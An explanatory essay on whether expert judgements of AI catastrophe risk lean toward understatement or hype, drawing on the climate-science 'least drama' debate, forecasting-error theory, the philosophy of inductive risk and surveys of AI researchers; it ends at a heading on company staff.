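# Do expert assessments of AI risk err toward understatement or hype?

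## The claim that climate scientists err toward the less dramatic result

Expert assessments of AI risk are judgements by researchers, forecasters and AI companies of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm, including human extinction. People who distrust these assessments often suspect exaggeration. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that many people took this for a blunder or for "fear marketing" shortly before a share listing that could value the company at $2 trillion. But experts could also understate what their evidence supports, and the best-developed argument that experts do this comes from climate science.

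### The argument

For about two decades before 2013, people who doubted human-caused warming had accused climate scientists of alarmism, often alleging that scary results brought in media attention and grant money. To test this accusation, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, collected earlier comparisons of projections with outcomes. Most of the projections came from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body whose scientist-authors periodically review the published research. They concluded that scientists instead tend to favour the less alarming of the conclusions their evidence allows. They called this "erring on the side of least drama", or, for short, the least-drama thesis.

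The claim rests on several under-predictions. In its third report, in 2001, the IPCC projected an average sea level rise of under 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, partly because the IPCC had projected too little ice loss in Greenland and Antarctica. In 2007, Arctic summer sea ice shrank to an extent well below the IPCC's worst case. None of the projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The permafrost case is weaker than the other two, because the omission should make projections too low but nobody had yet measured an under-prediction.

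Brysse and colleagues want to explain why climate scientists' errors fall on the side of understatement. James Hansen, a climate modeller who had complained in 2007 of "scientific reticence" about ice sheets, attributed it to scientists' wish not to say anything that later proves slightly wrong. The economist Ross Garnaut thought that scientists don't like to stray far from their colleagues' average. Brysse and colleagues reply that neither habit explains why the errors go in one direction. Fear of error should make people as wary of guessing too low as of guessing too high, and clustering around an average should leave estimates on both sides of the truth. So something must make over-prediction more embarrassing than under-prediction.

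Brysse and colleagues report an exception to this pattern in the IPCC's first report, of 1990, whose projections of both temperature and sea level turned out too high. They also concede that the comparisons they found cover only a small part of all climate projections. The evidence of a lean toward understatement is real but limited, since it comes from three later reports and a handful of related quantities.

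They suggest that the cause is the professional culture of science, especially its norms of restraint, objectivity, scepticism, dispassion and moderation. On their account, scientists put the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the accepted view, and they ask for more proof when the proposed change is more dramatic. A dramatic result also stirs emotion, which scientists regard as a threat to good judgement, so a colleague who announces one risks looking unserious. Because reputation matters a great deal in science, people learn to tone things down. The usual demand for 95% or 99% confidence has a similar effect, because it protects researchers from seeing effects that aren't there (a Type 1 error) but makes them more likely to miss real ones (a Type 2 error).

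Demanding strong evidence for new claims leads scientists to understate a danger only when the alarming claim is the new one. In climate science it usually was, because the accepted view was that the climate was stable. In a field where the accepted view is already grim, the same habit would make scientists slow to accept good news.

Politics is an obvious rival explanation. Climate scientists who made strong statements came under personal attack, especially in the United States, and some may have trimmed their claims to avoid it. Brysse and colleagues accept that this contributed, but they think it can't be the full explanation, since the IPCC draws its authors from all over the world and the pattern is older than the worst of the attacks. They also point to a dispute with no industry or party behind it. When geologists argued in the 1980s and 1990s about whether a meteorite had wiped out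 the dinosaurs, some resisted the idea because it was so spectacular. One palaeontologist, Dale Russell, said his colleagues preferred whichever hypothesis satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". But geologists had defined themselves against biblical catastrophes since the nineteenth century, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that physicists and chemists have no such history. The dinosaur case is therefore better evidence that geologists disliked catastrophes than that scientists in general do.

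### The West Antarctic ice sheet

Brysse and colleagues look most closely at the West Antarctic ice sheet. If it disintegrated, the sea would rise by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. Until the early 2000s, according to the Antarctic Environments Portal, scientists assessed the whole continent's contribution to sea level rise as close to zero, and some models showed it gaining ice. Satellites then revealed a sustained and growing loss. Parts of West Antarctica were changing much faster than the models predicted, so as the IPCC prepared its fourth report, due in 2007, it knew its models were unreliable on this crucial point.

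According to Brysse and colleagues, the IPCC authors had four options. They could use the models anyway and attach warnings. They could gather rough estimates made by simpler methods, though that literature was only just emerging and had not been peer reviewed. They could publish a figure that ignored changes in ice flow and label it a probable lower bound. They chose the fourth option, which was to add up the contributions they could calculate reasonably well (seawater expanding as it warms, mountain glaciers, and melting at the surface of the ice sheets) and include a small allowance that assumed the ice would keep flowing much as it already did. They published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, with a caveat. Individual scientists who published estimates soon afterwards went as high as two metres.

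Several of the people involved told O'Reilly that the choice was the best judgement possible with the information they had. Brysse and colleagues find it equally plausible that the choice was too cautious. They suspect that the effect is stronger in groups than in individuals, because a committee that has to agree on a text tends to drop outlying views and, in their reading, drops the dramatic ones first. This has some support from Neil Harris, a contributing author to the second and third IPCC reports, who told Brysse that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities.

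The 2007 range is a forecast of sea-level rise by 2100, so nobody can yet say that it was too low. It is lower than some other forecasts, but those could be the mistaken ones. Satellites have, however, confirmed that the 2001 rate was too low, by a little under two centimetres over the thirteen years in question.

### Schmidt's reply

The most direct criticism came from another climate scientist, Gavin Schmidt (2019), whose RealClimate post *The best case for worst case scenarios* called the examples "weak tea" as evidence for the thesis. In his view, they show that assessors prefer quantitative to qualitative reasoning and were bad at explaining what their predictions depended on. West Antarctica fits this well, because the 2007 assessment included what its scientists could calculate and left out what they couldn't, which happened to be a loss of ice. If the missing process had slowed sea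 level rise instead, the same rule would have made the estimate too high.

The two explanations do differ on one point, the decision not to call the range a lower bound. Doing so would have required no modelling and would have told readers that the omission biased the range low. The authors considered it and chose something else. Schmidt can attribute this to poor caveats, but Brysse and colleagues can ask why the caveats were poor in that direction. The public record of the decision doesn't seem to settle which explanation is right.

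Schmidt also offers counter-examples. Some researchers forecast the imminent disappearance of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and in 2008 another group forecast imminent global cooling. Schmidt was among the critics of both, and he says they objected to the weak physics, not the drama. He adds that the thesis is hard to refute because reticent scientists won't admit to reticence. A commenter under the post who signed as "stefan" (apparently Stefan Rahmstorf, who made the 2007 comparison of projected and observed sea level) disagreed in part. He wrote that scientists willing to make dramatic predictions are exceptions, that the rest know bold claims invite ridicule, and that consensus writing pulls a text toward the lowest common denominator.

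The counter-examples don't weaken the thesis much, because they concern individual papers and the thesis is strongest for collective assessments. Even Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a vice-chair of the IPCC, conceded to Scientific American that requiring a team of authors to agree on a text makes the process inherently conservative. But a conservative procedure is a different cause from a culture of restraint, and its effect would disappear wherever experts speak individually.

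### Temperature, and the tests since 2020

Climate scientists' most famous projection, the rise in global temperature, has not been an understatement. The world warmed by 0.33 °C in the 16 years after 1990, which is within the upper part of the range that the IPCC gave in 2001, and the studies that Brysse and colleagues reviewed mostly found temperature in line with projections after the first report. Even *Climate Scientists Erring on the Side of Least Drama* (dana1981, 2013), a summary that wholeheartedly endorses the thesis, describes the IPCC's temperature projections as exceptionally accurate. So the thesis can only apply to some effects of warming, mainly those that models handled badly, which is also where Schmidt's explanation works best.

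Sea-level projections have looked more accurate since 2013. Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf of Tulane University re-examined the IPCC's 1996 report, which had projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the following thirty years. The actual rise was about 9 centimetres, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the report underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 centimetres. Since the total was only about one centimetre too low, the report must have overestimated the other contributions combined, and that overestimate partly offset the ice-sheet error.

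Wang, Church and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations*, tested the projections of the IPCC's 2013 report and its 2019 update against data from satellites and 177 tide gauges. After removing the natural swings caused by El Niño and similar cycles, they found almost no gap between the projected and observed rates of sea level rise for 2007 to 2018. This test is weaker than it sounds, because half of that period had already passed when the 2013 report was written. Wang and colleagues also caution that the agreement leaves open how fast the ice sheets will lose mass late in the century, which was the main concern of the least-drama thesis.

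| IPCC report | Projected sea level rise | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | almost 8 cm over 30 years | about 9 cm |
| 2001 | under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year, 1993–2006 |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m by 2100, without rapid changes in ice flow | not known until 2100 |
| 2013, with 2019 update | 3.7–3.9 mm a year, 2007–2018 | 3.8–4.0 mm a year by satellite |

The IPCC has also changed how it treats the ice sheets. The sea level chart in its sixth report (2021) has an extra dashed curve showing how much further the sea could rise if the ice sheets gave way through processes the IPCC considers improbable but can't exclude. One source of the high numbers was a hypothetical mechanism, the collapse of tall ice cliffs under their own weight, which made Antarctica's contribution by 2100 twice as large as in other models. Nobody has observed the mechanism, and Dartmouth's *Study Finds Highest Prediction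 of Sea-Level Rise Unlikely* (2024) judged the prediction improbable. So a very dramatic possibility did get into an assessment. Unlike the 2007 worries, it had a numerical model behind it, which is what Schmidt would expect. But it was also included after years of criticism of the 2007 report, so it may only show that assessors correct for a bias once somebody has pointed it out.

In the newest test, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score the wording of about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six IPCC assessments and ten large American and British news outlets. Among other things, they compared each assessment's Technical Summary with the shorter Summary for Policymakers that the lead authors and member governments draw from it. The policymakers' version leaned toward the severe end of the technical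 text, mostly by stressing the higher figures within a reported range, and newspapers leaned further. Roger Pielke Jr., in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, puts the shift between the two summaries at 4% to 13% of the maximum possible on the scoring scale, with the peak in the 2007 report. He says the result "comprehensively refutes" the claim that climate scientists purposely underplay their findings. Pielke is a long-standing critic of the IPCC, though his 2008 comparison of projections with outcomes was used as evidence for the least-drama claim.

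That goes too far. Brysse and colleagues described an unintended bias, so showing that nobody underplays results on purpose doesn't refute their claim. More importantly, Galiani and colleagues compared one text with another and didn't check projections against observed sea level. The 2007 report shows how both findings can be right. The top of its range for sea level rise was 0.59 metres, so a summary that dwelt on that figure would count as leaning severe. Yet the figure was far below the two metres that some scientists were soon proposing, because the range left out fast-moving ice. Caution may affect which processes scientists include in the calculation, and emphasis may affect how people describe the result afterwards. The 2026 study does weaken the idea that restraint governs everything climate scientists publish.

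### What must hold for the argument to carry over to AI

So the climate evidence supports a fairly narrow claim, that assessors left out poorly modelled dangers and on several occasions this made their projections too mild. Professional norms are a plausible cause, but so are a preference for numbers and the practice of drafting by consensus. Four conditions would have to hold for the same reasoning to show that experts understate the risks of AI.

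1. There must be a checkable record. Brysse and colleagues could say "too low" only because satellites had measured the sea. For the largest AI risk no such measurement exists, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states flatly that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Forecasts of nearer events can be checked, but then someone has to argue that an expert who errs low on those also errs low on extinction.

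2. The experts must share a norm of restraint, one strong enough to make an alarming claim cost more than a reassuring one. Computer science has no equivalent of geology's old quarrel with catastrophes. It may have a substitute: the AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) that several cycles of failed hype had taught the field, by about 2012, to stop asking what would happen if it succeeded.

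3. There must be a reasonably stable body of assessors. One institution has projected the same quantities in six successive reports, which is why anyone can line up 1996 against 2001 and see whether the misses lean. If different people answer each time, or if people join the group because they are already worried (or already dismissive), a drift in the answers may only reflect who was in the room.

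4. No strong pressure may push the other way. In climate science the attacks from outside and the norms inside both favoured understatement, and Brysse and colleagues rely on that alignment. They knew of no comparable case of environmentalists attacking scientists for being too mild. A company that gains customers or investors by making its product sound formidable would push toward overstatement, and then nobody could infer the direction of the error from the norms alone. Even an accurate average might come from two large biases that happened to cancel, much as the ice sheets and the other contributions did in the 1996 sea level projection.

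## What counts as understating or overstating a risk

The IPCC's 1996 sea level projection was about right in total but too low for the ice sheets, so whether the IPCC understated the danger depends on which of the two figures we check. Accusations that AI experts understate or exaggerate risk are even vaguer, because critics use those words for several different faults.

### Beliefs, statements and errors

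Suppose an AI researcher tells a newspaper that there is a 1% chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2050, and a critic complains that this is far too low. The critic might mean that the researcher has misjudged the evidence, or that the researcher privately thinks the chance is 10% and said 1% to avoid looking like a crank. In the second case, the belief may be fine and the problem is the statement. Showing that a belief is wrong takes outcomes or better arguments. Showing that a statement differs from a belief takes evidence of what the researcher believes, such as an anonymous survey. Outcomes don't help much with this, since the misreported number may happen to be closer to the truth than the researcher's honest estimate.

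Forecasts can also be inaccurate without being biased in one direction. Suppose two people each forecast ten test scores. One misses by 20 points every time, five times too high and five times too low. The other misses by only 3 points but is too low on all ten. The first is the worse forecaster, but only the second shows a directional bias, meaning a tendency for errors to fall mostly on one side. The least-drama thesis is a claim about directional bias, so evidence that AI experts forecast badly doesn't support it unless their errors also fall mostly on one side.

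### Capabilities, harms and catastrophe

It also matters what the expert is assessing. A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, and a harm forecast predicts the damage AI will cause. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are the hardest of the three to check.

| Object | Sample question | What would expose an error |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What will the best system score on this test next year? | The score |
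| Harm | How much will fraud using AI cost in 2027? | Statistics, with arguments about what AI caused |
| Catastrophe | What is the chance that AI kills most people by 2100? | Very little, before the event |

A forecaster can underestimate what an AI system can do and still overestimate the harm it will cause. For example, a forecaster might expect a system to score 40 on a hacking test and hackers using AI to do $10 billion of damage, when the system actually scores 70 and the damage comes to $1 billion. Both errors can occur together because the damage also depends on whether people want to misuse the system, can get access to it, and can beat defenders who may have the same system. So even a consistent record of underestimating capabilities doesn't show that the same people underestimate danger.

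An overestimate and an underestimate can also cancel within a single probability of catastrophe. Suppose one expert gives a 25% chance that AI reaches some dangerous capability and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. Another is certain that AI will reach the capability and gives a 5% chance of catastrophe once it does. Ignoring catastrophes that don't need the capability, both put the overall probability at 5%, even though they disagree about both of its components. If AI then reaches the capability, the first expert should move to 20% and the second should stay at 5%.

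### Signed error and calibration

The signed error, which is the outcome minus the forecast, is positive when the forecast was too low and negative when it was too high. In the example above, it is +30 points on the hacking test and −$9 billion on the damage. Averaging signed errors over many questions of the same kind cancels errors in opposite directions and leaves any consistent lean. A positive average means the forecaster understated a danger only if higher numbers are worse. For a forecast of how many diseases AI will help to cure, a positive error means the forecaster understated a benefit.

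For yes-or-no events, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 5% then has a signed error of +0.95 if the event happens and −0.05 if it doesn't. If they make a hundred such forecasts and five of the events happen, the five positive errors add up to 4.75 and the ninety-five negative ones to −4.75, so the average error is zero. A forecaster is calibrated when their errors average about zero at every level of probability, so that about 5% of the events they call 5% likely happen, and about 60% of those they call 60% likely.

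A forecaster whose errors average zero can still be badly calibrated. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to events that happen 10% of the time, and a 70% chance to an equal number of events that happen 90% of the time. The errors cancel out, but both forecasts are too close to 50%. In assessments of AI risk, the same tendency would overstate unlikely risks and understate likely ones.

A single non-event is very weak evidence about whether a low probability was hype. Suppose an expert gives a 5% chance of some disaster this year, a sceptic gives 0.1%, and the disaster doesn't happen. The expert gave that outcome a 95% chance and the sceptic gave it 99.9%. The ratio of those two numbers (a Bayes factor) is about 1.05, so the outcome favours the sceptic only very slightly. A perfectly calibrated expert who gave 5% to each of fourteen unrelated disasters would still see none of them happen about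 half the time. The chance of seeing no disasters falls below 5% only with 59 or more such forecasts.

Forecasts of human extinction are hard to score because nobody would be alive to record that one came true. Anyone able to score them will find that extinction has not happened, so every expert who gave a probability above zero will have a negative signed error. A record built only from extinction forecasts would therefore make these experts appear to overstate the risk, even if their probabilities were too low.

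### Why people with equal beliefs report different numbers

Two honest people can hold the same belief and still report different figures if they differ in how much they mind being too high compared with being too low. Suppose a forecaster must name a single figure $x$ for an unknown score. The penalty is $a$ for each point of understatement if the score turns out higher than $x$, and $b$ for each point of overstatement if it turns out lower.

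Now consider nudging $x$ up by a tiny amount. Write $F(x)$ for the probability, in the forecaster's own view, that the score falls below $x$. With probability $1 - F(x)$ the score is above $x$ and the nudge saves $a$ per point. With probability $F(x)$ the score is below $x$ and the nudge costs $b$ per point. So it pays to keep raising the figure as long as $a(1 - F(x))$ is bigger than $bF(x)$, and to stop when they are equal:

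$$F(x) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The best figure to report is therefore the $a/(a+b)$ quantile of the belief, the value with that share of the probability below it. If both mistakes are equally bad, this is the median.

Two people might both believe that a test score follows a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. If one considers overstating the score four times as bad as understating it, that person will report the 20% quantile, which is 41.6. If the other considers understating four times as bad, that person will report the 80% quantile, 58.4. Their reports differ by almost 17 points even though they agree about the test. If they are right about the uncertainty, the first person's forecasts will be too low 80% of the time, and a historian comparing them with outcomes would find a clear directional bias.

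The costs needn't be money. Brysse and colleagues argue that over-predicting embarrasses climate scientists more than under-predicting, which would make $b$ larger than $a$. For a company that gains from making its product sound powerful, $a$ is larger than $b$. The effect also grows with uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, the two reports would differ by less than 2 points. Beliefs about AI risk are much more uncertain than beliefs in fields with good measurements, so unequal costs should distort AI risk estimates more.

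The same reasoning gives a threshold for issuing a warning. Suppose that failing to warn of a disaster that happens costs $a$, and that warning of one that doesn't happen costs $b$. If the probability of disaster is $p$, silence has an expected cost of $pa$ and a warning has an expected cost of $(1-p)b$. The warning is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

A person who thinks a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed disaster should warn only when the probability of disaster is above 80%, and a person who thinks the reverse should warn when it is above 20%. These are the two people from before, and 41.6 is the highest score that the first is 80% sure the system will reach. If a missed catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to warn at any probability above 1%, so someone can reasonably warn of a catastrophe they believe almost certainly won't happen.

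The 5% significance level used in many sciences isn't a threshold of this kind. It fixes how often a test would raise a false alarm if there were no effect, so a researcher who uses it hasn't demanded 95% certainty or implied that false alarms are nineteen times as bad as misses. Naomi Oreskes did read it as such a threshold, comparing scientists to a gambler who refuses a bet with nearly a 95% chance of winning. Error Statistics' *Significance Levels are Made a Whipping Boy on Climate Change Evidence* (2015) gives the lawyer Nathan Schachtman's objection that this reading confuses the significance level with the probability that the effect is real.

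### What the forecaster was asked for

Even when overestimating and underestimating a risk are equally harmful, the question an expert is asked can make the estimate seem too high or too low. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, criticizes the common practice of asking for "some" forecast and then scoring it by "some" measure. A forecaster asked for a best prediction may give the mean, the most likely value, the median or another quantile.

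Whether an expert reports the median or the mean matters a great deal for harms, because most of the expected damage may come from unlikely outcomes. Suppose an expert thinks a certain kind of misuse has a 10% chance of killing a million people and will otherwise kill nobody. The median is zero deaths and the mean is 100,000. If ten such dangers arise and one of them strikes, an expert who reports the mean is too high nine times and much too low once, and the errors average to zero. An expert who reports the median is right nine times and a million too low once, so the estimates are too low by 100,000 on average. The expert who reports the mean therefore looks like an alarmist if we count how often the estimates are too high, but unbiased if we average the errors.

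The choice of scoring rule can even favor a forecaster who ignores the evidence. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. An informed forecaster knew how the prices were generated and forecast their true average for the next day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The informed forecaster won easily on squared error. The pessimist narrowly won on the average size of the miss (0.96 against 0.97 for the informed forecaster), and the optimist won when the size of the miss was divided by the forecast. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either how they will be scored or which statistic to report. Surveys that ask for a probability avoid most of this problem, but interviews that ask an expert how bad things could get do not.

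### Inferring costs from errors

If forecasters err more often in one direction because they mind those errors less, it may be possible to infer from their errors how much more they mind one kind than the other. *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, by the economists Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), develops a method for this. It estimates how much worse a forecaster would have to consider one kind of error than the other for the observed forecasts to be sensible. It doesn't assume that the forecaster minds both kinds equally and is therefore irrational if the errors fall mostly on one side.

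On its own, this excuses too much, because some cost ratio would justify almost any lopsided record. So the method adds a check using information the forecaster had at the time, such as the previous error or the latest outcome. If the forecaster used that information well, one ratio should fit the whole record. If different pieces of information imply different ratios, the forecaster was ignoring some of that information.

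*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), by the same three economists, applies this to 108 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, who predict US economic growth. Ninety of them underestimated growth on average. Close to 30% of the 108 failed the test when it assumed that overestimates and underestimates were equally bad for a forecaster, but only about 5% failed when it allowed one to be worse than the other, which is roughly what chance would produce. For a typical forecaster to pass, overstating growth only had to be about one and a half times as bad as understating it.

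Elliott and colleagues also looked at 33 forecasters whose employers they knew. The six academics came closest to treating overprediction and underprediction as equally bad, while those in industry and banking varied more. The sample is tiny and they call the result by no means conclusive, but it is a hint that people's jobs affect the direction of their forecasts.

This approach has limits that would be more serious for AI. In the main study, Elliott and colleagues needed at least 20 quarterly forecasts from each person, and they warn that their tests are weak even then. They also show that real mistakes can be offset by unequal losses from forecasting too high or too low, so that a forecaster who uses information badly passes the standard test. The method could be tried on capability forecasts, where outcomes arrive every few months, but not on forecasts of catastrophe, where there are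 no outcomes to test against. Even when a forecaster has rational reasons to lean in one direction, the forecast still misleads a reader who takes it as a best guess.

### Is leaning toward caution a bias?

Some philosophers think that scientists' values should affect how much evidence they demand, which makes some leaning to one side legitimate. Rudner (1953) makes the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project scientists wanted to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't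 set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. One objection to Rudner is that scientists could report the probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner replies that saying the probability is $p$ already means accepting a hypothesis about the probability. This reply seems formally right but weaker than it sounds, because an expert who says "about 5%, and I could believe anything from 1% to 15%" leaves readers most of the freedom to apply their own values, unlike an expert who says "there is no danger".

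The dispute has continued, partly over the IPCC. Some defenders of value-free science cite the IPCC's careful language about uncertainty as proof that experts can avoid value judgements. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* rejects that argument. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

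*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) gives the best reason to think that probabilities don't solve the problem, which is that scientists make judgements long before anyone states a conclusion. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of rat liver in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts in the 1990 review couldn't agree on how to classify the slides and settled it by majority vote, and the state of Maine relaxed its regulation afterwards. A pathologist will tend to understate the risk by calling every borderline growth harmless, or overstate it by calling every one a cancer. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would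 normally help, but at the higher doses the liver damage made it obvious.

A probability computed from those slides would depend on the pathologists' choices, which readers couldn't see. Likewise, a probability computed from an AI system's answers to dangerous questions would depend on how someone chose to mark the half-right ones, which readers couldn't see either.

But Douglas limits the role of values. They can't count as evidence that a hypothesis is true, so seeing a tumour because one wants to see it is an error. They may only help to decide how much evidence is enough, given how bad a mistake would be. This gives a workable way to judge expert statements about AI risk. An expert who thinks the chance of disaster is 3% and calls for regulation because 3% is too high is making a respectable value judgement. An expert who thinks 3% and says 20% to get the regulation passed is misreporting.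 An expert whose evidence fits anything from 1% to 10%, and who picks a number near one end, falls between these two cases. That choice is defensible if the expert discloses it, but otherwise it will look the same as bias in any record of forecasts.

The word "caution" doesn't help, because people use it for erring in either direction. Brysse and colleagues define a cautious estimate as one that errs toward the less alarming side. William Anderegg meant much the same when he said, in remarks released by CIRES, an environmental research institute in Colorado, that IPCC assessments "may err too much on the side of caution". For a regulator deciding about dioxin, caution would usually mean assuming the worst until someone shows otherwise. An AI researcher could cite a lack of evidence as grounds for refusing to discuss extinction or for wanting to halt development, and call either position cautious.

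### Hype about products and hype about risks

"Hype" is also used in different senses. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, uses it only for inappropriate exaggeration of the benefits of science and technology, and calls inappropriate exaggeration of the risks "alarmism". Others use "hype" for both. *The hype effect*, for example, an experiment in which 622 people in the United States watched news segments about AI, varied the amount of exaggeration separately from whether the news was good or bad.

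Intemann thinks exaggeration can occur entirely by omission. She cites press coverage of athletes who credited their recoveries to injections of platelet-rich plasma. Most of the articles never claimed scientific support for the treatment, but they also didn't mention that trials had failed to find any. She also thinks that whether an exaggeration is "inappropriate" depends partly on values. Her example is the biologist Patricia Hunt, who in 1998 noticed that a chemical called BPA, leaching from plastic cages, was damaging the eggs of her mice. Hunt warned the public when the evidence of danger to humans was still thin, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. Intemann argues that Hunt wasn't an alarmist if even limited evidence of harm to babies is reason enough to warn the public.

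Warning about a 5% chance of harm can be right when the stakes are high, but it would still be wrong to describe that harm as likely. A product claim is hype when it overstates a system's abilities or benefits relative to the evidence, and a risk claim is hype when it overstates the probability or size of a harm in the same way. A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a claim is hype, since a company can profit from a true warning.

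AI is unusual in that the same claim can both warn of a danger and advertise a product. A company that announces its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon is also saying that the model is very capable, which makes the charge of "fear marketing" plausible. But the company could be telling the truth about its product and still be exaggerating the risk, if the model has all the knowledge the company describes but amateurs still get stuck in the laboratory. If a company calls its model harmless when it isn't, it is hyping its product by understating a risk.

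## Professional pressure on AI researchers to stay quiet about speculative risks

The least-drama thesis applies only to professions that penalize overstating a danger more than understating it. AI research is a younger field with a brasher culture than climate science, so it isn't obvious that AI researchers ever had this reason to keep quiet about catastrophe, or that they still do.

### How the subject became embarrassing

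According to David Krueger's *Facing AI extinction*, AI researchers had repeatedly promised human-level machines since the 1950s, and funders had cut their support when the machines didn't arrive. By 2012 most researchers had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field began to worry about human-level AI again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, although in Krueger's experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves. The worry was also easy to dismiss because no one could safely test whether an AI system would kill everybody.

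Some AI researchers still feared another bust after 2012. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that produced chatbots. Of those who took a side, 30% expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by at least half within ten years.

As in climate science, the alarming claim was the new one, because the accepted view was that human-level AI was far off. But AI researchers had another reason to stay quiet. Warning that machines may soon be dangerously capable implies that the field is about to succeed, a claim that had embarrassed it before. Researchers who had learned not to oversell AI would therefore avoid the warning too, even if they had no view about the danger.

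Krueger knew the arguments about AI seeking power and resisting shutdown before 2012, but he assumed that researchers must have good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, he decided that the reasons were mainly cultural and historical. If other newcomers made the same assumption, researchers could have stayed quiet about these risks even if nobody was punished for speaking.

This is one man's recollection, though, and he thinks his colleagues were wrong. Two better-known researchers who spoke up late give different reasons. Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023) that for most of his career he hadn't thought about how people could turn his research to harmful ends, because the results seemed so far from human abilities. He now considered this "wrong and short-sighted". He also told TIME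 how hard it is to accept that work you believed would help humanity may be catastrophic. It took him the winter and much of the spring after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to adjust. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023, told the New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He also said that leaving let him talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google.

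Both men mainly blame a bad forecast, and Bengio adds a reluctance to think ill of his life's work. Neither says he feared his colleagues' ridicule. This testimony can't rule out fear, since people may prefer to remember making an honest mistake than being afraid to speak. But if they are right, they underestimated the risk privately as well as in public, and an anonymous survey at the time would not have revealed the understatement.

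### Did researchers hide what they thought?

In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 active NLP researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then what share of their peers they thought would agree. Comparing the answers helps to test for hidden opinions, because if many people hold a view but keep it to themselves, their peers should underestimate how common it is.

Respondents underestimated how common some critical views were among their colleagues. Two-thirds thought that most research in their field was of dubious scientific value, but the average guess was 19 percentage points lower. Michael and colleagues suggest that the critics may be less likely to speak up in public. The largest error was an overestimate. Respondents guessed that about 47% of their colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field,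 but only 17% did.

Respondents guessed their colleagues' views on artificial general intelligence (AGI) about right. AGI roughly means AI as capable as people across most tasks, though the survey left the definition to respondents. The survey found that 58% agreed AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and respondents had guessed a split near the middle. So there doesn't seem to have been a large group of secretly worried NLP researchers in mid-2022, before ChatGPT. In the same survey, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder wording.

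The test has weaknesses. Only about 5% of eligible researchers took part, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, where people often argued about AGI. The survey also came ten years after the period Krueger describes, so a taboo could have existed and faded. And a researcher who knows that half the field agrees with her can still worry that someone from the other half will review her paper.

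That last worry is about the professional penalty that the least-drama thesis depends on, and there is hardly any evidence on its size. Michael and colleagues mention a junior researcher who avoids an important topic for fear of reviewers, but the example is hypothetical. Nobody seems to have measured whether papers on catastrophic risk fared worse in review, or whether their authors had more trouble getting jobs or grants. The effect on reviews wouldn't be very hard to measure. Reviewers could receive the same paper with or without a paragraph connecting it to human extinction, and the difference in scores would show the size of the penalty.

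Any general taboo on discussing speculative AI risks must have been weak by 2025, since 77% of the 111 AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some academics still treat the subject as unserious. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) mentions Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who told the Guardian in September 2026 that Terminator scenarios distract from real issues. But her public criticism is not evidence that anyone who disagrees feels unable to answer.

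### What company staff risk by speaking

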